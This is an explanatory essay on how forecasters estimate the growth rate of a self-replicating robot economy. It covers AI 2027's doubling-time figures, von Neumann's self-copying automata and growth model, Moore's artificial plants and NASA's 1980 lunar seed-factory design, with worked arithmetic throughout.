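# How Forecasters Estimate the Growth Rate of a Self-Replicating Robot Economy

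## What a doubling time for a robot economy measures

A robot economy is a set of robots, factories, mines, power plants and computers that together can produce more of themselves with little or no human labour. None exists yet. Forecasters of advanced AI write about it because it would remove a limit on ordinary economies, which cannot manufacture workers. A firm with more machines than people to run them gains little from buying another machine, but this limit would disappear if machines did all the work, including building more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, calls the resulting acceleration an industrial explosion. Forecasters usually state its speed as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a constant rate of growth, and their figures range from a few hours to a couple of years.

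*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is one of the most widely read of these forecasts. It describes a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027 and then turn to industry. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones where the governments waive red tape and AI acts as central planner. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year on its own output, and it doubles faster because it also trades with the human economy. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, which does not change the doubling time. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July 2026 interview, give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028.

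The baseline in the scenario is today's world economy, which doubles roughly every twenty years. An appendix compares this with fast-growing countries such as China that have doubled their output in under ten years, a car factory that produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, insects and plants that multiply within weeks, and bacteria and algae that need only hours. These figures describe the doubling of very different things, including national income, tonnes of cars and living tissue, so comparing a doubling time of one year with one of twenty means little unless it is clear what is doubling in each case.

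### The arithmetic

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount it gains in each short interval is proportional to the amount already there. If g is the continuous growth rate per year, the quantity after t years is e^(gt) times what it was at the start. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the formula:

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

The twenty-year baseline implies a growth rate of g = 0.693/20 = 0.035, or about 3.5% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which the scenario's appendix cites, uses about 3% a year as the ordinary extrapolation for the world. That rate corresponds to a doubling time of 23 years, so twenty is a fair round number.

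A doubling time of one year gives a continuous growth rate of g = 0.693, but the economy grows by 100% over the year because each month's growth builds on that of the months before. At 3%, the continuous and year-on-year rates are so close that it doesn't matter which one a source quotes, but at 100% the difference is large. Putting the year-on-year rate of 100% into the doubling-time formula would give just over eight months instead of twelve. The formula g = ln(1 + r) converts a year-on-year rate r to the continuous rate.

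Kokotajlo and colleagues also write that growth in their story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which is a factor of 10^1.5, or about 31.6. Dividing a doubling time of twenty years by 31.6 gives 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, and at that rate an economy triples in a year. The one-year doubling time for a self-sufficient zone implies only a twentyfold acceleration, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The two figures are roughly consistent, since trade is supposed to shorten the doubling time and 1.5 orders of magnitude is a rough estimate.

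The plot is harder to reconcile with these doubling times. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled every zone and large parts of the ocean. In the little more than a year since the end of 2028, the zones would have grown a bit over twofold at a one-year doubling time and not quite fourfold at 7.6 months. If robot output grew at the same rate, it would be between two and four million a month. American factories already build about a million cars a month on land, so that much robot production probably would not require large parts of the ocean. The final chapters therefore seem to require faster growth than the appendix's figure, presumably because the machines keep getting better. Forethought expects similar acceleration, with the growth rate doubling by the time the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If that is right, any single doubling time measures the growth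 rate at only one moment.

### Robots made, robots in use, capital and GDP

Forecasts give doubling times for at least four quantities: the number of robots factories make in a year, the number of robots in use, the capital stock, and gross domestic product (GDP). The capital stock is all the buildings, machines and infrastructure in use at a given time, and GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces for final use in a year. These quantities can grow at very different speeds in the same economy.

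"A million robots a month" is a rate of production, which doesn't determine a doubling time on its own. Suppose that 12 million robots are in use at the end of 2028, that output then stays at a million a month, and that no robot wears out.

| End of year | Robots in use at a constant million a month | Growth during the year | Average monthly output that would double the number in use |
|---|---|---|---|
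| 2028 | 12 million | – | – |
| 2029 | 24 million | 100% | 1 million |
| 2030 | 36 million | 50% | 2 million |
| 2031 | 48 million | 33% | 4 million |
| 2032 | 60 million | 25% | 8 million |

An observer at the end of 2029 would report that the robot population doubles every year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Early growth looks even faster from a smaller starting number. If there are 3 million robots at the start, the first doubling takes three months. Wear slows later growth. If each robot lasts five years, the number in use stops growing at 60 million, because by then every new robot replaces one that has worn out. The stock keeps doubling at a steady rate only if production also keeps doubling, as in the last column.

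Industrial robots today show the same gap between production and the number in use. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use rose 9% in 2025, to 5 million, while annual installations rose 11%, to more than 600,000. The number in use therefore grew by a little over 400,000, and nearly 200,000 of the new robots replaced retired ones. At these growth rates, the number in use would double in about eight years and annual installations in under seven.

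The doubling time also depends on which machines count as robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts 2025 output at about 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every eight years. Epoch AI warns against relying on the humanoid trend because it starts from such a small base. The robots in *AI 2027* include humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and many of the factory machines cannot move. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also included mining and construction robots. A million robots a month could therefore represent very different tonnages of machinery, depending on the mix.

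Capital stock matters most for self-replication, and robots are a small part of it, so robot output can rise rapidly while the capital stock barely grows. In the scenario's other ending, the leading AI company sets out to buy a tenth of America's car factories and convert them, which might yield 100,000 robots a month. Robot production would have risen from almost nothing to 1.2 million a year with no increase in the number of factories.

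The scenario's growth path rests largely on this kind of conversion. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team started from how fast the American economy turned to war production in the Second World War, when car plants began making bombers. They then assumed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster, a figure he calls a guess. He argued that the best industrialists build much faster than merely good ones, whereas the best would perform about equally well if human managers were near a hard limit. That is a decent reason to think a better manager could beat the wartime record, but it doesn't particularly support a factor of five over two or ten. The estimate also describes how quickly managers can redirect existing factories to a new product, so the scenario's million robots a month by the end of 2028 is no evidence of how quickly a set of machines can build a second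 set from ore and sunlight.

One problem with using GDP to compare a robot economy with national economies is that a small robot economy has little effect on total output. If the robot economy accounts for 1% of world output and doubles in a year, it adds only 1% to world output. World GDP growth is therefore a poor guide to the robot economy's growth rate early on, though a few more years of doubling would change that.

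The other difficulty is prices. Statisticians add up cars, haircuts and software by weighting each by its price, and the prices of goods collapse when machines make everything, including more machines. For this reason, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does not convert an estimate of physical output into GDP. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gave the example of an economy whose only good is the horse. The usual index of consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so it rises without limit as they multiply. But an endless supply of horses may leave a person worse off than a middle-class American is today. An index of this kind does not distinguish a robot economy that makes more and more of the same goods from one that invents new ones.

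The same team has since published figures in GDP. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, describes a world in which governments deliberately hold AI back. Rodriguez and Cox report that GDP in this scenario grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, a doubling time of thirteen and a half months, and that nations cap growth at one doubling a year. A reader's comment on the project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, which is 7.6 doublings in ten years, or one every sixteen months on average. These doubling times are close to the one year in the 2025 scenario, but that figure was for a set of industrial zones with no politically agreed ceiling on growth, while these are for all the goods and services people buy, under a treaty.

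The twenty-year baseline shows how far the forecasts depart from experience, but it is a poor guide to what machines could do because today's growth rate depends so heavily on people. Binder points out that the present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it made, with identical machines in both cases. China's record shows that a large country can double its output in under a decade with human workers, partly by buying equipment and methods that already exist elsewhere. Doubling in one year would still be up to ten times faster, and no national economy provides evidence about doubling times in that range.

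### Self-replicating factories, seeds and closure

One doubling time can describe robots made, robots in use and capital stock only if every part of the system grows at the same rate, so mines and power plants must double along with the robots. The simplest system that would grow this way is a self-replicating factory, a set of machines that can together build a working copy of the whole set, even if no single machine can copy itself. For example, a foundry can cast the frame of a lathe, the lathe can cut parts for a robot arm, and the arm can assemble another foundry, lathe and arm. Forethought thinks individual robots will probably never replicate themselves, and instead expects an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

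The seed of such a factory is the initial set of machines from which it grows. Its size matters about as much as the growth rate. A seed equal to a thousandth of the world's capital stock needs ten doublings to match the rest, which takes ten years at one doubling a year, while a seed equal to a tenth needs a little over three. Forecasters care so much about converting car plants because it enlarges the seed and so saves years of copying, even though it doesn't make the machines copy themselves faster.

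Closure is the degree to which a system can make everything needed to copy itself. It must import whatever it cannot make. Kokotajlo and colleagues' estimate that the zones would double in about a year if they were truly autonomous assumes full closure, which the zones of 2028 don't have. Importing helps early on, because the robot economy can buy steel, parts and old machinery from a human economy many times its size and grow faster than it could alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this advantage to fade as the robot economy's needs outgrow what people can sell it.

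Even a small gap in closure requires large imports as the factory replicates. Suppose a 1,000-tonne seed factory can make 99% of its own copy by weight and imports the other 10 tonnes as computer chips and precision bearings. The tenth doubling adds 512 copies at once and needs 5,120 tonnes of imports, about five times the weight of the original factory. Unless outside suppliers can double their deliveries as often as the factories double, the factories' growth slows to the rate at which deliveries grow.

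## Von Neumann's theories of self-copying machines and growing economies

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes two common objections to the idea of a factory that builds its own copy. The first is that the factory would need a complete plan of itself. Because the plan is part of the factory, it would have to contain a plan of itself, which would contain another, without end. The second is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. On this view, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could build an assembly line.

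John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, answered both objections in a 1948 lecture on how a machine could copy itself. A forecast of a robot economy also needs a growth rate, which the lecture did not give. The rate comes from a model he had developed years earlier to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when its industries supply one another. That model does not include self-copying machines.

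### The constructor, the copier and the controller

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1951) imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple machine part float in large numbers. He asked whether a machine built from these parts could assemble an exact copy of itself. His solution has three working units and a stored description.

The constructor takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts. The copier takes a description and makes a second one just like it, without carrying out any of the instructions. The controller sets the other two to work in the right order. The description is itself an object made of the same parts, like a punched tape, and every machine in the scheme has a slot to hold one. Someone then writes a description of the three units together and puts it in the slot, and the machine goes through these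 steps:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a second set of three units with an empty slot.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine.

The new machine matches the first, description included, and can begin again.

The description covers only the three working units, not itself, so the regress never starts. The second machine still gets a description because the copier duplicates the first machine's description mark by mark, without interpreting it. The machine thus uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Von Neumann pointed out that the order of events is not circular either, because the three units are complete before anyone writes their description.

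A living cell does much the same. It reads its DNA as instructions for making proteins, and before it divides it copies the DNA without interpreting it. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, credit von Neumann with drawing this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He made the comparison with genes himself, but suspected that a real gene holds only general cues rather than a full description of the organism.

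The self-copier becomes more like a factory if the description covers some other machine in addition to the three units. Each round then produces one of that machine along with a new copy. A robot economy that makes anything for people has the same structure, and the time it spends on the extra product is not available for copying.

### The threshold of complexity

On the second objection, von Neumann conceded that simple machines can only make machines simpler than themselves. A machine tool, for example, is usually more complicated than the things it makes. But he argued that above a certain minimum level of complication, machines can build others as complicated as themselves or more so. In his scheme, the extra complication comes from a longer description of the machine to be built.

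Von Neumann acknowledged that he had no measure of complication. In 1949 he guessed that a self-copying machine would need at least millions of elementary parts, but said he had no good estimate. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as a part. Freitas and Merkle mention a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, almost finished robot. It would copy itself by a literal definition, but the design would be trivial because someone else would have done nearly all the work.

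Copying alone takes far fewer than millions of parts. In 1989 John Byl, a Canadian mathematician, designed a pattern of 12 squares on a computer grid that copies itself in 25 steps, but it makes nothing else. Von Neumann's threshold applies to machines that can also do other work and pass on changes to their design. He claimed only that such a threshold exists, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out how small the seed of a self-replicating factory can be.

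### Floating parts and grids of cells

The version with the reservoir is called the kinematic model because it deals with movement and contact. Freitas and Merkle describe eight kinds of part that von Neumann considered. Four handle signals, and the other four are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts on command, a tool that welds two parts together and a tool that cuts them apart. The machine catches whatever drifts into it and tests the part to identify it. For example, a muscle contracts when the machine stimulates it, and a girder carries no signal. If the part is the wrong one, the machine throws it back and tries another. The description is a chain of girders in which a protruding girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0.

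Von Neumann found this version hard to treat rigorously, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid instead. In the cellular model, which von Neumann worked on in 1952 and 1953, space is an infinite grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, a cell's new state depends on its own current state and those of its four neighbours. Most cells start in the blank state. The other states carry signals, join or delay them, turn blank cells into working ones, or occur briefly while a cell is changing.

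A machine in this world is a pattern of cells. To copy itself, it extends an arm into blank space and converts the cells at the tip one by one, following the description. The offspring stays inert during construction. According to Freitas and Merkle, the parent then copies the description into the offspring's memory, switches the offspring on and pulls back the arm. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, cites a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for one machine with its description. Von Neumann died in 1957 without finishing the design, and others completed it.

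The grid made it possible to prove theorems about self-copying. Cotler and colleagues, for instance, proved that a system able to carry out every possible computation may still be unable to support self-copying patterns. They designed a one-dimensional row of cells along which small computing heads move, leaving marks. A head stops for good if it meets another head or enters cells that another has marked. A single head can still compute anything a computer can, given enough room and time, but no head can pass information to another, and nothing in the system can keep producing active copies of itself. The theorem is about idealised grids, so it doesn't apply directly to physical machines. It does mean that being able to compute anything isn't enough to build a successor, which also depends on what the surroundings allow.

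Neither of von Neumann's models involves making parts. The kinematic machine finds girders and muscles ready to use, and the cellular machine turns empty space into components on command. Both models leave out mining, smelting and chemical processing, which make up much of a real supply chain. Von Neumann also set energy aside, perhaps meaning to add a battery later as another kind of part. Taylor and Dorin note that the machines can't maintain themselves either, so outside damage could easily ruin one. These omissions don't undermine the logical result. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that no machine can reproduce out of nothing, but neither can a human being. But the growth rate depends heavily on whether a machine's surroundings supply ore or finished motors.

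The cellular model's design also can't determine how long copying takes, because its time steps, or ticks, have no length in seconds. Umberto Pesavento published the first working version, with slightly different rules, in 1995, and it takes about 63 billion ticks to make one copy. A computer running a thousand ticks a second would need two years, while an ordinary desktop machine with better software now copies the same design in minutes.

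Self-copying does not guarantee exponential growth. Each machine in Pesavento's version can make only one copy, so the population rises by one per round and reaches 11 after ten rounds, whereas doubling every round would produce 1,024. Later designs can copy themselves repeatedly, but their populations cannot keep doubling at a steady rate because space is limited. Signals travel at most one cell per tick, so the area of the grid that one machine's descendants can reach grows only with the square of the time.

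### Moore's artificial living plants

In *Artificial Living Plants* (*Scientific American*, October 1956), the American mathematician Edward F. Moore became the first person to propose a practical use for such machines. He doubted that anyone would build von Neumann's kinematic machine, since it would be useful only as a demonstration. He proposed a machine that would use sunlight for power and make its own parts from natural materials. The first would stand on a seashore. Air would supply nitrogen and oxygen, seawater would supply magnesium, sodium and chlorine, and the beach would supply silicon and possibly iron and aluminium. Owners would harvest the machines for their materials, much as farmers harvest cotton.

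Moore agreed that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler to design, but its output would stay constant, while the number of artificial plants would grow exponentially. In the passage reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, he calculated that if the net reproduction time were one year, there would be more than a billion plants after 30 years.

The arithmetic is right, since one plant doubling every year for 30 years becomes 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 plants. A factory that made one plant a year would have made 30. The word "net" matters because the population must double even after losing plants to breakdown or harvest. The result is also sensitive to the reproduction time. If each doubling takes two years instead of one, 30 years allow only 15 doublings, which yield 32,768 plants.

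Moore assumed the one-year figure and didn't derive it from the time needed to extract magnesium or wind a motor. Taylor and Dorin report that he expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part. He thought the research would take five to ten years and cost $50–70 million in the best case. He did see one physical constraint on the rate. The energy needed to build a plant rises with its mass, while the sunlight it collects rises only with its surface area. A plant twice as high, wide and deep has eight times the mass and four times the surface, so it would need twice as long to collect the energy for its copy. Moore therefore wanted the machines to be small, or at least very thin.

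Moore's test of success was that the plants should reproduce faster than money doubles at compound interest, because otherwise an investor would do better leaving the money in the bank. At 5% interest money doubles in about 14 years, so a plant that took much longer than a year to copy itself could still be profitable. Moore also recognised that the growth would have to stop, since the plants would soon fill the oceans and continents. If each plant occupied 100 square metres, a billion would cover an area about the size of Iceland, and 13 more years of annual doubling would be more than enough to cover the entire surface of the Earth.

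### An economy that makes its own inputs

Calculating a reproduction time, rather than assuming one, requires adding up everything that goes into a copy. Von Neumann already had the mathematics for this. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes an economy in which industries make goods mostly out of one another's products. He had presented the paper at Princeton in the winter of 1932 and published it in German in 1937.

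Von Neumann's model economy has a list of goods and a list of production processes. Each process lasts one period, say a year, and turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. A machine that survives the year counts as both an input and an output. He handled wear by treating a new machine and a used one as different goods, and he broke longer processes into one-year stages with half-finished products in between.

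He then made three strong assumptions: that doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its outputs, that natural resources and labour are unlimited, and that the economy reinvests everything beyond the workers' necessities, which he counted as a cost of production, much like fuel.

For such an economy to grow steadily, with every industry expanding by the same factor α each year, this year's output of each good must cover next year's needs:

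α × (amount of the good that all processes use this year) ≤ (amount that all processes produce this year)

The condition must hold for every good at once, so for any mix of industries, the good whose output is smallest relative to its use sets the limit. Shifting effort towards that good raises the limit until another good becomes the scarce one, and the best mix makes the limit as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that a best mix always exists and that the highest α is unique, although more than one mix may reach it. Economists call α − 1 the von Neumann growth rate. It is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, and the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln α.

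The proof that α has only one value assumes that every good plays at least a small part in every process, as an input or an output. Otherwise the economy could split into unconnected pieces that grow at different rates. Von Neumann also proved that the interest rate in this economy equals its growth rate. If plants like Moore's ever became a large part of the economy, interest rates would presumably rise towards the plants' own growth rate, making it harder for them to pass Moore's test of growing faster than money in a bank.

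Nothing guarantees that α is above 1. If industries use up more than they produce, the fastest "growth" available is a decline.

Unlimited labour was the least realistic of these assumptions for the economy of the 1930s. A robot economy comes closer to meeting it, because robots can be produced like any other good. Unlimited ore, land and sunlight are no more realistic than they were then, and the economy can grow at a steady rate only until one of them runs short.

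### Steel and machines

A made-up economy with two goods shows how the calculation works. One machine working for a year can make 2 tonnes of steel. Alternatively, it can take 1 tonne of steel and assemble one new machine. Machines do not wear out, assemblers can use steel in the year it is made, and new machines start work the following January. With 12 machines, the possibilities include these:

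| Machines making steel | Steel made | Machines free for assembly | New machines | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 tonnes | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 6 tonnes | 9 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 tonnes | 8 | 8 | 67% |
| 6 | 12 tonnes | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 16 tonnes | 4 | 4 | 33% |

The stock grows fastest with a third of the machines on steel. With three of the twelve on steel, three of the nine assemblers stand idle for lack of material, and with six on steel, half the steel is wasted. If s is the share on steel, steel output per machine in the whole stock is 2s and assembly needs 1 − s, so 2s = 1 − s and s = 1/3. The stock then grows by two thirds a year, so the annual growth factor α is 5/3 and the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(5/3), about 1.4 years.

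Counting the machine time needed to build a new machine gives the same growth rate. Assembly takes one machine-year and making the tonne of steel takes half a machine-year. Each new machine therefore takes 1.5 machine-years, so the number of machines grows by 1/1.5, or two thirds, per year.

If we consider only assembly, the stock doubles every year, because each machine builds another in a year. That would be correct if steel were free, as the parts are in von Neumann's reservoir, or if the robot economy bought all its steel from outside, for as long as the suppliers could keep up. The difference between doubling times of 1 and 1.4 years compounds. At the slower rate, Moore would have about 4.5 million plants after 30 years instead of a billion.

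Speeding up one step of production helps less than it appears to. If assembly took half as long, building a new machine would take one machine-year in total, and the stock would double in a year. Making steel twice as fast would reduce the doubling time only to about 1.2 years, because steelmaking takes less of the total machine time. Even with instant assembly, each new machine would still require half a machine-year of steelmaking, so the stock could at most triple each year.

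Even with the same machines and recipes, the result also depends on when each product becomes available for use. Von Neumann's own rules are stricter than those in the table, since a process must have all its inputs when the year begins. Steel made this year can then be used only in next year's machines. Because next year's stock is bigger, more steel must be made in advance, and the share of machines making it rises from 33% to 44%. The condition for steady growth becomes α² + α = 4, which gives α = 1.56, so the stock grows 56% a year and doubles in just under 1.6 years. At the other extreme, if all steel and machines could be used as soon as they were finished, growth would be continuous at a rate of 0.667 and the doubling time would be 0.693/0.667, a little over one year.

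An economy with complete closure, meaning it can make every part of itself, still has no doubling time if its machines wear out faster than it can replace them. If every machine in the table wore out after a year, 12 machines would be replaced by only eight, and the economy would shrink by a third each year.

The example makes growth easier than it is in a real economy, because any machine can do either job, so the economy can adopt the best split on its first day. A blast furnace can't assemble robots, so a real economy that starts with the wrong mix must first build the industries it lacks, and it may grow more slowly than the von Neumann rate until it has them. Real economies also have hundreds of goods, which makes the table much larger but doesn't change the principle. Researchers have since calculated the rate for the United States from its national accounts.

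## Designs for self-replicating factories, from NASA's 1980 lunar study to small machine shops

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts, and Moore assumed a copying time of one year without working out what his artificial plants would contain. In the summer of 1980, four people working for NASA tried to design a factory that would start from soil and sunlight. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes their design, a 100-tonne factory for the Moon that copies itself in a year. The team chose the one-year copying time before sizing the machines, so it isn't a finding of the study.

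### How NASA came to design a lunar factory

The idea reached NASA's leadership through a 1979 workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. According to Freitas and Merkle, participants compared two ways of making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon from a first shipment of 100 tonnes of machinery. The job would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it made more machinery first. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a speech that the technology already existed and that development would take a decade or so.

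NASA paid for a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara the following summer. Its leaders informally agreed to avoid self-replication because they thought it was too controversial, but Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that someone look at it. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then broke away to form their own team. Together with the three other teams' work, the whole study took about 10,000 hours, or roughly what five people work in a year. Freitas edited the official report and later co-wrote the history, so he is the main source on his own design.

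The team wanted such a factory to cut costs. Lunar workers and freight are expensive, but a factory that could enlarge itself would need only one big delivery. The team described two versions. In von Tiesenhausen's, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making products, so one factory becomes 40 after three generations. Its solar station covers tens of square kilometres and produces tens of gigawatts. Freitas's version, which the team worked out in more detail, needs 1.7 megawatts. His factory is presumably much smaller, but a difference of thousands of times between two designs from the same summer suggests that neither figure is firm.

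### The 100-tonne seed

Freitas's seed lands folded up and takes a year to unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for its parts:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 | not estimated |
| Five paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 kW |
| Two mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380 kW–11 MW |
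| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly robots, warehouse, vehicles and repair robots | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 | supplies the factory |
| Total | 63–146 | 0.47–11.5 MW |

Assembly and repair robots first put up a small temporary solar array and three navigation beacons, and two mining robots, which resemble front-end loaders, level the ground. Paving robots then lay the floor, each using two mirror dishes 5.4 metres wide to focus sunlight on the soil and melt it into slabs a metre square and three centimetres thick. Each paving robot makes about six slabs a day, and the floor takes a year. The mining robots also dig soil from a pit around the factory, bring it in and carry the waste back.

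The chemical plant sorts the minerals and dissolves them in hydrofluoric acid, which separates the silica from the metals. It supplies aluminium, iron, magnesium and silicon, as well as the acids it uses. A casting robot makes moulds by pressing a pattern into wet plaster or carving it, then casts most parts in aluminium. A laser trims parts that need a closer fit. Other equipment deposits aluminium vapour to make thin sheet and spins melted basalt into fibre for insulating wires, while a separate plant makes computer chips. Robots then assemble the parts into machines and install them at the edge of the disc, so the factory grows outward.

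The central computer stores the plans. Nobody has written a full description of the seed, but the team estimated that it would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick today.

Solar cells form a roof three or four metres above the whole disc. At 15% efficiency, which the team assumed for von Tiesenhausen's factory, each square metre yields about 210 watts in lunar sunlight. Supplying 1.7 megawatts takes about 8,100 square metres, and the disc has 11,300. The upper estimate of 11.5 megawatts would need 55,000 square metres, nearly five times the disc's area. The design therefore works only if the chemical plant's power use is near the bottom of its range. The team expected it to be, because dissolving minerals in acid takes much less energy than roasting them.

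### Where the one-year replication time came from

The team chose one year as a provisional figure so that work could begin. The seed's mass of 100 tonnes was also provisional. Freitas and Merkle list the reasons for it: NASA could plausibly land that much, some equipment could not be made much smaller, earlier studies had reached similar figures, and Frosch had used the number in public. They say the team assumed one year for similar reasons.

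The team then sized the machines to meet the deadline. A new factory needs 4,000 tonnes of soil, so the mining robots must deliver an average of 0.127 kilograms per second over a year. The team allowed eight hours for a round trip of 40 kilometres, including time for repairs and other jobs. At that rate, the two robots must together bring back 3.7 tonnes per trip. A loader has to weigh about 1.2 times its load to avoid tipping over, so the two robots must together weigh about 4.4 tonnes.

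The chemical plant has to take in the same 0.127 kilograms of soil a second. Earlier designs for space factories weighed between 140 and 600 tonnes for each kilogram of soil they could take in per second, so this plant would weigh roughly 18 to 76 tonnes. The casting robot has to make a million parts in the year in batches of 100, which leaves 52 minutes for each batch and about 30 seconds to shape each mould. A six-month deadline would have doubled the weight of the mining robots and chemical plant and halved the time the casting robot had for each batch.

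The exercise does test whether the deadline is plausible. A factory that makes 100 tonnes of machinery a year can copy itself in a year only if it weighs no more than 100 tonnes, and the estimates run from 63 to 146 tonnes. Dividing those weights by the yearly output gives a replication time between 0.63 and 1.46 years, the closest thing in the study to a derived figure. It is still weak evidence, because the estimate for the largest item, the chemical plant, is based on comparisons with other factories that existed only on paper. Also, the low estimate for parts fabrication, 137 kilograms, can't include the chip plant, which the team put at 7 tonnes.

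NASA's factory doubles every two calendar years. Its doubling time is one working year, and in the team's growth table each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night.

Freitas and Gilbreath also write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years. Those are working years too, and simple doubling would give only 51,200 tonnes a year by then. The million tonnes comes from a faster schedule, in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. The team wrote the time needed to reach N factories as

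T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The first term is the year of unpacking. The second allows half a year to build the second factory, but building it that fast would take two factories working together, and only one exists. Correcting this error reduces the number of factories after ten working years from 12,367 to about 4,550, and output from 1.2 million tonnes a year to 455,000. Even the corrected schedule requires thousands of factories to divide up the work on a single copy without losing any time.

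### Materials closure: 18 elements instead of 84

The team aimed for full closure, with no imports at all. For materials, this means that the chemical plant must supply every substance in the factory and every substance its processes use. The team's measure was the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the plant must process for each kilogram of new factory. For a single element:

extraction ratio = share of the element in the factory / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

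Hydrogen determines how much soil the plant needs, because extracting enough of it takes more soil than any other element, and the same soil also supplies the others. The design needs 200 kilograms of hydrogen, or 0.2% of the factory's weight, mostly for water, ammonia and acids. Lunar soil contains about 55 parts per million of hydrogen, and the team assumed that the plant recovers 93% of any element. The plant therefore needs 0.002/(0.000055 × 0.93), or about 39, tonnes of soil per tonne of factory. The team used a ratio of 40, which gives 4,000 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne factory.

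A factory made of the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses would need far more soil, with a ratio of nearly 3,000. Freitas had earlier described a factory that extracts all 84 from asteroid material, with a ratio of 26,800 and a replication time of 500 years. Throughput determines the replication time in that design, because the plant must dig through enormous quantities of rock to get enough of the rarest elements.

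The team redesigned the factory to use fewer substances. They listed the materials needed for the structure and electronics, added every chemical needed to make those materials, and did the same for each added chemical until the list stopped growing. The final list has 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other chemicals. Some of the substitutions are inefficient. For example, nitric acid plants on Earth use platinum as a catalyst, but platinum is too rare on the Moon, so the team went back to an eighteenth-century method that passes nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, with a yield of 2.5% at best.

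The budget has almost no slack. Planned uses take up 95% of the hydrogen, leaving 5% for leaks and spills. The chips need a few kilograms of boron, but the team couldn't specify how to extract it without knowing more about the Moon's boron minerals. They also acknowledged that a full proof would require adding up every element in every machine, which they had not done.

For all three mixes of materials the team examined, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the factory's weight. The last few per cent of closure would take ten to a thousand times as much soil, so Freitas and Gilbreath thought it might be more economical to import 5–10% by weight. Engineers call such imports "vitamins", and the supply of them has to grow as fast as the factory does.

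### Parts closure and what the team left open

Parts closure means that the factory can make every screw, bearing and lens it contains. Proving this would require a complete parts list, and the team estimated that compiling and checking one would take tens of thousands of hours even for the simplest system, more than the entire summer study took. Instead, they worked from the mass of a typical part. Aircraft parts average about a kilogram and car parts about half that, so they assumed 100 grams, which gives the seed a million parts. They guessed that there would be about 1,000 different kinds.

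The team then listed the common types of machine part, such as bolts, pulleys, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that four processes could make them all: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. They called this a plausibility argument, which seems about right, because casting and cutting can produce the right shape, but a ball bearing also has to be hard, smooth and very nearly round.

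Von Tiesenhausen argued more generally that a finite set of machines can make every machine part, including its own. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, which take a finite number of operations to make, and one machine can often make several kinds. The industrial economy is already such a set, but a lunar factory needs one that weighs 100 tonnes, and Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines can be.

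They also describe how a parts list can keep growing. Each part needs a machine to make it, and that machine may contain new kinds of part. If each part adds an average of 0.5 new ones, a list of 1,000 grows to 2,000 and stops. If the average is 0.9, the list grows to 10,000, and at 1 or more it grows without limit. The team did not estimate this average, which largely determines how big the seed must be.

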